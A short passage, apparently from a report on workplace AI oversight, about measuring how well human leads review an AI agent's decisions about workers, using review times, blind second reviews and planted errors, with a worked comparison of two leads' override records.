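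Time per review is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A review may be long only because the lead stepped away with the case open, and experienced people can speed up without missing more, as the breast-screening experts did. The company should look for reviews that are too short for anyone to have opened the evidence, and for sudden changes in review time after the group grows. It shouldn't reward leads for speed, since holding them accountable for speed doesn't reduce automation bias.

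Counting overrides is of little use unless someone also checks how many were right. This requires a second person to judge each case without knowing which answer came from the lead and which from the agent. The check takes time, and the second person and the lead may reasonably disagree on decisions about workers.

Suppose two leads have similar queues. In a month, one overrules the agent five times and is right every time, while the other overrules it 60 times and is right 45 times. If the first catches 20% of planted errors and the second catches 75%, the first is probably overruling only the most blatant mistakes. The second corrected 45 errors and introduced 15, a net gain of 30 compared with the first lead's five, although the company still has to find and fix those 15.
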